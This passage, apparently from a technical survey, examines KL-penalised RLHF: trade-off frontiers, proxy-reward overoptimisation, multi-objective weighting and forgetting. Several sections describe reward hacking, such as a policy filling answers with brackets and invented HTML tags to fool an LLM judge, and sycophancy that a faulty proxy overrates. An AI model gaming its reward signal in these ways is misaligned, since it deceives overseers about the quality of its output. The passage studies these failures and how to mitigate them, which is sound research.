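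They then varied β for DAR and several standard methods, using Qwen2-7B on three datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, provided the rewards, and each point on the graphs came from an evaluation on 1,000 prompts. DAR's curve was the highest on all three datasets.

However, the horizontal axis measures different quantities for different methods. For DAR, it shows the combined penalty with weights α and 1 − α, while for the other methods it shows the divergence from π₀. Suppose α = 0.1, a value the researchers used in other tests, and a policy is 10 nats from π₀ but has barely changed since the last update. Its combined penalty is then about 1 nat, so DAR's curve would lie further to the left even if its policies were no better.

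The mathematics also shows that the second penalty cannot raise the true frontier. Suppose each update reaches its best policy exactly. Starting from π₀, the first update gives the tilted policy for β. The second multiplies λ = 1/β by (1 − α) and adds 1/β, which gives another tilted policy with a smaller coefficient. After t updates, the coefficient is

αβ / [1 − (1 − α)^t].

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the effective coefficient on divergence from π₀ is 0.05 after one update, 0.026 after two and 0.0077 after ten, and it approaches 0.005. All these policies are on the ordinary frontier for divergence from π₀. This calculation leaves out DAR's limits on the weights and its rescaling of rewards, which affect how fast the coefficient falls. The second penalty thus limits how far each update moves the policy, and the higher rewards in the PPO experiment may come partly from a weaker penalty on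 divergence from π₀. DAR may still train models better than PPO does, but to find out, the researchers would have to plot every method's divergence from π₀.

### Why β does not determine where a run ends

If two methods train the same network and one earns more reward at the same divergence, the other is not on that network's frontier. In the sentiment experiment, DPO and PPO both trained GPT-2-large. The network could therefore represent the better policies that DPO found, so PPO's shortfall must come from training. When best-of-n beats a trained policy, the evidence is weaker, because the network may be unable to reproduce best-of-n's choices in a single draw.

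In theory, a run with penalty β ends at the point on the frontier where the slope is β. In practice, its final reward and divergence also depend on the algorithm, the learning rate, the number of updates and the random seed. A run with β = 0.1 can end with a smaller divergence than one with β = 0.2 that trained for longer. Researchers should therefore compare algorithms at the same divergence rather than at the same β.

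The horizontal distance from the frontier is a useful measure of the shortfall. If a model reaches its reward at 8 nats when 5 would be enough, its objective is 3β lower than that of the best policy with the same reward. The shortfall is larger if a different point on the frontier is optimal for that β.

### What can distort a graph

Checkpoints from a single run show how the model changed during training, not what different values of β would produce. The points for trained models in the graphs by Monteiro Paes and colleagues are such checkpoints. An early checkpoint may be far from maximizing J for the β used in training. It can still be a good policy for a larger β, as the DAR calculation shows, but an ordinary training path is not guaranteed to follow the frontier.

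The way researchers estimate the divergence can also distort the curve. A formula that gives only an upper limit shifts points to the right, while reweighting a limited sample can cut the curve off. The sampling temperature affects the estimate too. He and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the samples came from a slightly different policy from the one whose probabilities the network computes. An estimate that ignores the temperature mixes the two policies.

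Some training programs log divergence per token instead of per response, and the two measures can rank models differently. A model with a divergence of 10 nats over 50 tokens has 0.2 nats per token. A model with 12 nats over 100 tokens has 0.12 nats per token, so it is further from the reference per response but closer per token.

Dividing total divergence by total length also undermines the proof that the frontier is concave. Suppose the reference policy writes 10 tokens on average and a tuned policy writes 50, with a divergence of 10 nats, or 0.2 nats per token. Choosing between them with equal probability for each response gives an average of 30 tokens and a divergence of at least 4.3 nats. That is at least 0.14 nats per token, which is more than 0.1, the average of the two policies' values. A mixture of two policies can therefore have a higher divergence per token than the average of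 theirs, which never happens with divergence per response.

Averages over prompts can hide a poor allocation of divergence. Best-of-n has about the same divergence on every prompt, regardless of how much the rewards vary. The best policy with the same average divergence diverges more on prompts where there is more reward to gain. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Best-of-100 then raises the average reward by 2.51, which is 83% of the 3.01 possible at the same average divergence. It achieves 93% of the possible gain when all prompts have the same spread.

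### Testing for a dent

A point is in a dent if it lies below the chord, the straight line between two other points, one on each side of it. If the gap is larger than the measurement error, no β makes that point the best of the three.

Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | KL (nats) | Average reward | J at β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 5 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
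| High | 10 | 2.20 | 0.70 |

The chord from the low model to the high one has a slope of 0.15 and reaches a reward of 1.45 at 5 nats, so the middle model's reward is 0.05 below the chord. When β equals the chord's slope, the middle model's J is also 0.05 lower than that of the other two. J is convenient because each response has a single score, r − 0.15 · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], whose variation includes the errors in both reward and divergence.

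If these scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the researcher evaluates 1,000 independent responses per model, the distance below the chord has a standard error of about 0.039. A distance of 0.05 is then only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With about 2,500 responses per model, the same distance would be two standard errors. Using the same prompts for all three models would usually reduce the error further.

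Sampling more responses cannot reduce the variation between training runs, so the researcher should also repeat each run with several seeds. A graph with ten points has 120 possible sets of three, and a few are likely to fail the test by chance, so it is better to choose the chord before looking at the results.

Even a clear failure can mean different things, depending on how the models were trained. In a sweep of β, each run is supposed to maximise J for its own coefficient. If the middle model is below the chord, the low or the high model has a higher J at the middle model's β. All three share the same network, so the middle run missed a better policy that the network could represent. A point below the chord in a sweep is therefore evidence of poor training, and perfect training would never produce one, even if the network's frontier had a dent.

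A dent would instead appear as a wide gap between two models. Since untested coefficients can also leave a gap, the researcher should first try more values of β between those of the two models. If every run still ends on one side of the gap or the other, the next step is a method that can reach a dent, such as an augmented Lagrangian.

The published graphs are poorly suited to these tests. He and colleagues drew a parabola through each method's points, and a parabola bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot show a local dent. The curves in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* are smoothed averages of noisy runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit by assuming that every distribution is available, which rules out dents. The gap between that limit and a trained model below it reflects both what the network cannot represent and what training failed to find.

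## When the reward is an imperfect measure of quality

Sweeping β finds the best trade-offs between KL divergence and the score that training optimises. In RLHF, that score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality people want. When the two differ, a policy on the proxy's frontier can have a much lower true reward than another policy with the same divergence.

### A sweep towards the wrong response

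In the example with three responses, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose C only looks good and its true reward is −1, while A and B have true rewards of 0 and 1. Training uses only the proxy, so each β still selects the same tilted policy:

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.110 | 0.080 |
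| 1 | 0.124 | 0.322 | 0.140 |
| 0.824 | 0.213 | 0.402 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 | 3.673 | 1.812 | −0.699 |
| limit 0 | 4.605 | 2 | −1 |

Along the proxy sweep, the true reward starts at 0.08, peaks at 0.144 when the KL divergence is 0.21 nats, and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Tilting towards the true reward would give 0.32 at 0.21 nats. At 2.41 nats, the proxy sweep produces a policy with a true reward of −0.31. A policy that always gives B would have a true reward of 1 at the same divergence, and tilting towards the true reward would approach that policy.

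No value of β reaches these better points when training uses the proxy reward. A divergence budget or a Chebyshev weight doesn't either, because both select from the same tilted policies and the two ends of the frontier. A budget of 0.21 nats, or a threshold on the proxy reward as in constrained RLHF, could stop training at the peak but could not raise that peak. The developer would also need some true rewards to find the peak.

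Adding a second parameter barely helps. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues raise the reference probabilities to a power before tilting, which can make the reference policy either more or less concentrated. In the three-response example, no positive power achieves a true reward above 0.155, whatever the tilt. A negative power combined with a negative tilt could bring it close to 1, but the developer would have no reason to try that without seeing true rewards.

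The true reward turns downward because of how the two rewards vary together. When λ = 1/β rises, each response's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the response's lead over the average proxy reward. Multiplying these rates by the true rewards t(y) and adding them up gives

d(true reward)/dλ = Cov(r, t),

the covariance of proxy and true reward among the current policy's responses. Since the divergence grows at a rate of λ · Var(r), the true reward gained per extra nat is

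β · Cov(r, t) / Var(r).

Each extra nat of KL divergence raises the proxy reward by β. At β = 1 in the example, an extra nat raises the proxy reward by 1 but the true reward by only 0.10. The covariance between the two rewards is zero at β ≈ 0.82 and negative for smaller β. It is positive under the reference policy, so a developer who compared the two rewards on that policy's responses would find that they generally agree.

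Limiting the divergence does offer some protection. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality to explain why. If e(y) is the size of the proxy's error on a response, then for any κ > 0,

average error ≤ (KL + log E₀[exp(κ · e)]) / κ,

where the left side is an average over the tuned policy's responses and E₀ is an average over the reference policy's. The E₀ term stays the same during training. A small divergence therefore keeps the average error small, provided that the reference policy very rarely produces responses with large errors. At the peak in the example, the average error is 0.26 and the tightest version of this limit is 0.38.

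### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Asking people to judge every policy along such a curve would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

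The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the curves well. With d = √KL and the initial policy's score set to 0, they are:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and neither is the penalty coefficient. If b were zero, the gold score would grow with the square root of the divergence, as the best possible reward does when rewards are normally distributed. The b term bends the curve downward, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

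The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller b and higher peak gold scores. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

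Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline on its own. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected true reward is then above average by a fixed fraction of the proxy's lead:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped being useful.

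### What the KL penalty changed

All of these PPO runs had a penalty coefficient of zero. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several different penalties. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold score, so the gold curves overlapped. A larger penalty only made a run settle earlier on the shared curve. The paper compares this effect to early stopping.

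The penalised policies were closer to the proxy's frontier, so they solved the training problem better, but their extra proxy reward brought no extra quality. A developer in this setting could save checkpoints from one unpenalised run and get the same trade-offs between gold score and divergence as from a sweep of β.

The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They mostly used default PPO settings and had less confidence in this finding than in the paper's other findings. Overlapping curves also show only that average scores match, so a penalised policy and an early-stopped one may still respond differently to individual prompts.

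PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its divergence from the initial policy even when β = 0. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

The optimisation method did change the gold curve. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, though it peaked at a higher gold score in a comparison at equal proxy reward. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

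### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and similar methods train directly on preference pairs, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

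As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with weak penalties often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fit about as well as their formula, so the data aren't enough to choose between the two.

The same β had different effects on different models and methods. The smallest model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately. IPO generally kept divergence lower than DPO did at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A correction for response length changed the curve of win rate against divergence but didn't prevent the decline.

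This happens partly because preference data covers very few of the possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and the data contains two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, and it is lowest whenever they are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% of the time and the third response 98% of the time, although the data contains no information about the third.

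Developers also could not have used the usual training statistics to choose β. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred had little or no relation to its win rate.

### How much divergence the data can support

If a proxy's errors come from limited data, more data should make a larger divergence budget worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the two are related. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no policy can gain more than

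σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the square-root limit again. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit a given prompt, and the data doesn't help choose among the rest. The logarithm appears because the best of N normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so a budget above 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this figure by 2.3 nats but the largest possible gain by only 14%.

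Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. But the rule doesn't give a precise number of nats, because p is a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. Also, the gain they prove is achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which is only 1.5 nats in the same example, instead of log(1 + 2pM).

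Their proof that such gains are achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, which levels off once the data can't support further improvement. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy scores some responses higher than the data justifies.

To test the prediction, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score best-of-n could reach at any n. They repeated this with tilted policies, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses.

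The peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M). Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, a line in √(log M) explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and the data could not distinguish between log M and √(log M) at this proxy size. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

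These fits concern the height of the peak and don't directly test whether the divergence there grows with log M, which matters more for choosing a budget. The experiments also involved no policy training, and an imperfectly trained policy might peak at a different divergence.

### Changing which policies training finds

A developer can also try to raise the gold curve itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with reference resets, which replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals during training.

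In theory, resets should have no advantage over a smaller β. Each stage tilts the previous policy further, as in DAR's repeated updates, so i stages produce the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/i.

In real training, by contrast, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62% to 78% and Qwen 2.5 0.5B's from 54% to 70%, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored about 82% with or without resets. When gold score was plotted against divergence from the initial model for Pythia 1B, resets outperformed every fixed β tested, and lowering β did not bring it level with resets.

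Ackermann and colleagues think that resets help by leading training to flatter solutions, where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the proxy reward. They argue that true quality rarely differs much between similar responses, so if the proxy reward differs a lot between them, it is probably wrong. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient and the proxy's errors on the model's current responses shrank together towards the end of each stage. However, resets also require many more training steps, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of flatness.

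Gradient regularization directly favors flat solutions by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. To estimate the effect of this term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

In a test on general instructions, the researchers tuned the strength of each method separately and used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the responses. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularization and no KL penalty won 59% of comparisons. It won 53% when trained with a KL penalty and 44% with neither. For the two smaller models, gradient regularization's advantage over the KL penalty was about 1.6 percentage points. These figures compare each method's best result rather than results at equal divergence, so they are weaker evidence about the frontier than the graph for resets.

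The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses between discrete tokens. The theory also doesn't cover proxy rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region. In that case, gradient regularization could make the problem worse.

Changing the reward signal can also raise the peak. Alongside their limit on proxy errors, Wang and colleagues developed a method that covers every reward function within some distance of the proxy. A policy's regret under each function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function, and the method minimises the largest regret. In training, this becomes a bonus for responses with a high proxy reward but a low probability.

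In a test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, optimising the worst-case regret raised the gold reward to a peak of 1.43 above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 32 nats. Standard GRPO peaked at 1.27 above the start, at 39 nats. Optimising the worst-case reward instead reduced the peak gain to 0.79, and averaging several reward models reduced it to 0.94. The comparison did not include a sweep of β, so it doesn't show how a well-tuned KL penalty would have performed.

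### Correcting the proxy

In the three-response example, a developer who learned the true reward of C could correct the proxy and then sweep β as usual. But finding the responses that need correcting is difficult, because a sample from the reference policy may not contain C.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using a model with one good response and many rare bad ones that the proxy overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad responses, which together make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and the proxy scores each one 1 point higher than the good response. The proxy looks accurate on typical output, but at β = 0.1 the tilted policy gives a bad response 99.6% of the time.

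Suppose experts then label a sample of responses, and the developer corrects the proxy only for those. According to the paper's theorem, if the sample comes from the reference policy, the resulting policy will very likely still give bad responses at least 96% of the time, even with 7,000 labels. The paper instead proposes envelope sampling, which draws responses from a policy already optimised against the faulty proxy and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. About 1,540 labels are then enough to find every bad response with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

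Collecting new labels repeatedly during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would raise the gold score by b · d · log k. They assumed, but did not test, that a and b stay the same and that the distances from successive rounds add up. The formula must also fail for large k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

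### Training without a penalty

When a program can check answers reliably, the proxy is close to the true reward, and a KL penalty may only slow learning. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty. They also report that the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability, but that those of the later Kimi K3 did not.

Whether this works depends on the checker. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the response with the correct answer in front of it. The models then had these accuracies on test problems:

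| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, dropping the penalty improved the smaller model by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. When the judge supplied it, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty. In the smaller model's runs, the researchers saw responses fill up with brackets and invented HTML tags that earned undeserved rewards from the judge.

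Even the program's reward measured more than correctness, because it included points for following a set format. Trained without regularization, the smaller model over-optimized for those points, which hurt its accuracy.

On MATH, a harder set of questions with a rule-based reward, unpenalised training also made the model worse in the hardest categories. Its accuracy there fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy in the easiest categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. But a model that stops solving hard questions also loses reward, so this seems more like a failure of optimisation. Training with gradient regularisation avoided the decline and finished with an overall accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without it.

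Even with a perfect checker, a small positive β would help keep the variety of the reference policy's correct answers, because an unpenalised objective does not reward that variety.

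## When average reward and average divergence do not settle what is acceptable

A developer may want a model to be safe as well as helpful, to change little on any single prompt, to keep skills that the training prompts don't test, or to express more than one point of view. Each requirement needs its own measure, and usually its own coefficient.

### Counting the coefficients

Suppose one reward, r₁, measures helpfulness and another, r₂, measures safety. Together with low divergence, the developer has three objectives, and the Pareto-optimal policies generally form a surface instead of a curve. With k objectives, counting KL divergence, the frontier generally has k − 1 dimensions. Only the ratios between the k weights matter, so a weighted sum also gives the developer k − 1 free choices. With three objectives, these can be β and the weight w on helpfulness:

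E[w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂] − β · KL.

The best policy is the reference tilted by the combined reward:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp([w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y)] / β).

With w fixed, varying β traces only one curve on the surface. For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to answer a risky question fully, refuse, or give a careful answer. The full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the refusal scores the reverse, and the careful answer scores 0.7 on both. With w = 0.5, average helpfulness and average safety are equal at every β, and neither exceeds 0.7, so no β can meet a requirement that average safety be at least 0.8. Setting w = 0.3 and β = 0.1 does meet it, with average scores of 0.84 for safety and 0.36 for helpfulness.

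Training on a single reward can push real models to similar extremes. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on helpfulness alone and got average scores of 9.5 for helpfulness and −11.8 for harmlessness. A model trained on harmlessness alone scored −7.2 for helpfulness and 13.1 for harmlessness, because it refused most prompts.

When the policy can be any distribution, the mixing argument works for any number of rewards. Varying w and β together therefore reaches the whole surface, apart from improper points like those at the ends of the two-objective frontier. However, trying ten values of each takes 100 training runs, and a third reward would raise this to 1,000.

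### Combining separately tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, reduce the cost to one training run per reward. They tune a separate model for each reward at the same β, so each ideal model πᵢ is proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/β). Raising the models' probabilities to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplying them gives

π₁(y)^w · π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ π₀(y) · exp([w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y)] / β),

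which is the tilted policy for the combined reward. The developer can therefore change w without retraining.

At β = 0.1 in the example, the model tuned for helpfulness answers fully 95% of the time, and the model tuned for safety refuses 95% of the time. Each gives the careful answer less than 5% of the time, so choosing between them at random would rarely produce it. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights produces the careful answer 79% of the time, because it is the only response that neither model makes extremely unlikely.

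Adding the reference policy to the product lets the developer change β too, as in DeRa. In principle, three models are then enough to cover the whole surface of trade-offs among helpfulness, safety and divergence.

In practice, the method, called multi-objective decoding (MOD), combines the models one token at a time, so it has the same approximation error as DeRa. It also picks the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama 2 7B that they tuned with PPO for the quality and the faithfulness of Reddit summaries. Across 11 weightings, MOD generally got higher reward than either averaging the models' parameters or retraining with PPO for each weighting.

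On a chat task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's when the three rewards had equal weight. Retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better. The researchers could not measure MOD's KL divergence directly because MOD does not sample its responses, so some of its extra reward may come from moving further from the reference policy.

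### Minimum standards

A weight on safety doesn't directly set a minimum level of safety. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes maximising one reward while keeping the others above minimum scores. In one test, its researchers scored responses from Zephyr-7B for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further would have gained little.

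The paper's method, SITAlign, needs no further training. Before choosing each token, it takes ten likely candidates and uses a baseline model to complete the response from each one. It scores the completions, estimates a Lagrange multiplier for each minimum score, and uses the multipliers to weight the scores. It then raises the probability of candidates with high weighted scores. The weights can therefore differ between prompts and even between tokens.

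The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD on prompts about safety. They set the minimum harmlessness score at the level where responses won or tied 50% of comparisons with the baseline. SITAlign met this minimum and beat MOD's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness by 22.3%. When the minimum was for humour instead, its advantage was about 10%.

However, MOD scored higher on the reward that had a minimum score, so the two methods reached different trade-offs. MOD might have matched SITAlign with less weight on that reward. The result supports setting minimum scores as a convenient way to choose a trade-off, but it doesn't show that adjusting weights cannot reach the same policies.

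A minimum average score also permits individual failures. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains a model to be helpful while a Lagrange multiplier limits a measure of harm. Li and colleagues write the problem with a limit that applies to every response. In their tests, Safe RLHF's average harmlessness score was 1.83, on the safe side of a limit at zero, but only 68% of its responses counted as harmless, because very safe responses offset the unsafe ones in the average. A developer who cares how often the model fails can replace the graded score with 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The average is then the failure rate, which an ordinary multiplier can limit.

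### A limit on each prompt

A single β gives the highest average reward for a given average divergence, but the divergence can vary widely between prompts. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy gains σ²/β in average reward and diverges by σ²/(2β²) nats, so a prompt with three times the standard deviation has nine times the divergence.

Suppose a developer has two equally common prompts, a factual question with σ = 0.5 and a request for a story with σ = 1.5. The table compares three ways of choosing the coefficients:

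| Method | β, question | β, story | KL, question | KL, story | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β, averaging 2.5 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.50 |
| One β, at most 2.5 nats on each prompt | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 1.86 |
| Separate β, at most 2.5 nats on each prompt | 0.22 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

If the developer accepts at most 2.5 nats of divergence on either prompt, the policy in the first row exceeds the limit on stories. Raising the shared β until stories meet the limit keeps the policy closer to the reference model on questions than the limit requires. Separate coefficients let divergence reach 2.5 nats on both prompts and recover much of the lost reward.

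No single β selects the policy in the last row. It is not Pareto-optimal for the two averages, because another policy has the same average reward with an average divergence of 2 nats instead of 2.5. But the other policy diverges by 3.6 nats on stories, which is unacceptable to this developer.

A developer cannot tune a separate coefficient for every prompt, so the coefficients have to follow a rule. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its divergence is limited to ε nats, the rule is β = σ/√(2ε). Dividing each prompt's rewards by σ and then using one β has the same effect.

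GRPO already does something similar. The version that Matrenok and colleagues describe subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO may therefore spread divergence more evenly between prompts than maximising J would, but with a somewhat lower average reward.

### Skills that the training prompts do not test

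The KL penalty compares the two policies only on the training prompts. If the policy could be any distribution for each prompt, changing its responses to other prompts would not improve the training objective. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others.

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem with InstructGPT in 2022. PPO training on customers' prompts lowered the model's scores on public tests, including two of reading comprehension, SQuADv2 and DROP. To repair the damage, they added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data:

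γ · E[log π(x)],

where x is a passage of that text and γ sets the strength of the term. The 175-billion-parameter models had these scores out of 100, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Model | SQuADv2 | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.9 | 35.9 |
| After PPO | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| After PPO with the pretraining term | 69.9 | 33.3 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered less of the lost performance. It raised the SQuADv2 score from 43.7 to 59.9, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3, but raised the DROP score only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Most of the loss on DROP had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

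The researchers also tried to fix the problem with β alone, setting γ to zero and using the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. They raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its default value, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model's test scores never fully recovered and its reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 27.8 worked well for all model sizes. The pretraining term did not replace the KL penalty, since human ratings were still best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

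A limit on divergence protects other skills if it applies to prompts that use those skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that keeping KL divergence small on an earlier task's data limits how much performance on that task can fall. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 nats on an earlier task's prompts can lower the success rate there by at most 10 percentage points. Limiting divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

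### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Divergence on the new prompts might still predict forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest evidence that it does in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network could solve the new task in many ways, since any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit.

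A quadratic curve in KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across reinforcement learning and supervised training. The researchers also calculated which correct labels required the least divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the distribution a model learns matters more than the training method.

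These figures are for KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence in the usual penalty. With the usual penalty's divergence instead, the curve explained 93% of the variation. For a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting on unrelated tests.

Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across several models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it was often associated with a smaller loss of instruction-following ability. Each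 correlation in that paper is based on only six models.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting can also depend on the training method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relationship for evolution strategies, which search by making random changes to a model's parameters, but none for GRPO. With GRPO, performance on the earlier task stayed stable over a wide range of divergences.

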